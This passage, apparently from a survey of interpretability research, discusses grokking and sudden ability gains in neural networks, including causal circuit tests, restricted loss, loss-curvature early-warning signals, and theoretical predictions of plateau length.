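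Deleting a circuit from a trained network shows that the network needs it at that moment, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability. The survey describes a stronger test of causation by Olsson and colleagues, on the language models whose use of earlier text improved abruptly. They changed the architecture so that the relevant circuit could form more easily. One-layer models then gained an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models made the transition earlier. Other researchers trained a model to fill in missing words while suppressing an attention pattern that tracks grammar, and the grammatical ability that normally follows this pattern appeared later.

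### Attempts to fix the measure or the timing in advance

On some tasks the rule is known before training. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses such a task, whose correct answers form a checkerboard over a 48-by-48 grid of inputs. The pattern determines which part of the output to keep for restricted loss and delete for excluded loss, so both measures can be defined without a finished network. This avoids the hindsight problem for that task, but not for tasks whose solution nobody knows. The comparison covers only four runs, all clear cases of grokking, so it cannot reveal false alarms.

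*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the task. According to the paper, they reveal hidden progress on parities, modular addition and group operations. However, these measures show only that something is changing, whereas a falling restricted loss shows that the rotation algorithm is getting better.

Another general signal is the curvature of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. During grokking, the weights move mostly along one direction. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which curvature at right angles to that path increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. Blocking the part of the gradient at right angles to the path prevented grokking, but artificially raising the curvature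 did not speed it up, so the curvature is at most part of the cause.

An increase of up to a thousandfold is hardly gradual, so this signal doesn't support the view that grokking is a smooth change inside the network. A signal that changes early is useful for forecasting even if it doesn't change smoothly, but smoothness matters for judging whether the internal change is sudden.

Internal measures are still weak at forecasting the transition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict its timing from their measures because they have no general criterion for how far a measure must move first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings as retrospective. A fair test would fix the measure and its warning threshold on one set of runs, then apply both to new runs as they train, including some that never generalize.

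Theories have made better predictions than monitoring has. In Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model, one can calculate the length of the plateau from quantities known before training, and halving the strength of the useful signal doubles the plateau's length. The survey also credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with predicting two effects and then confirming them in experiments. They explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that is more efficient under weight decay. From this they predicted that a network that has grokked would lose its ability to generalize if training continued on a small enough dataset, and that a network trained on a dataset of some intermediate size would generalize late but only partly.
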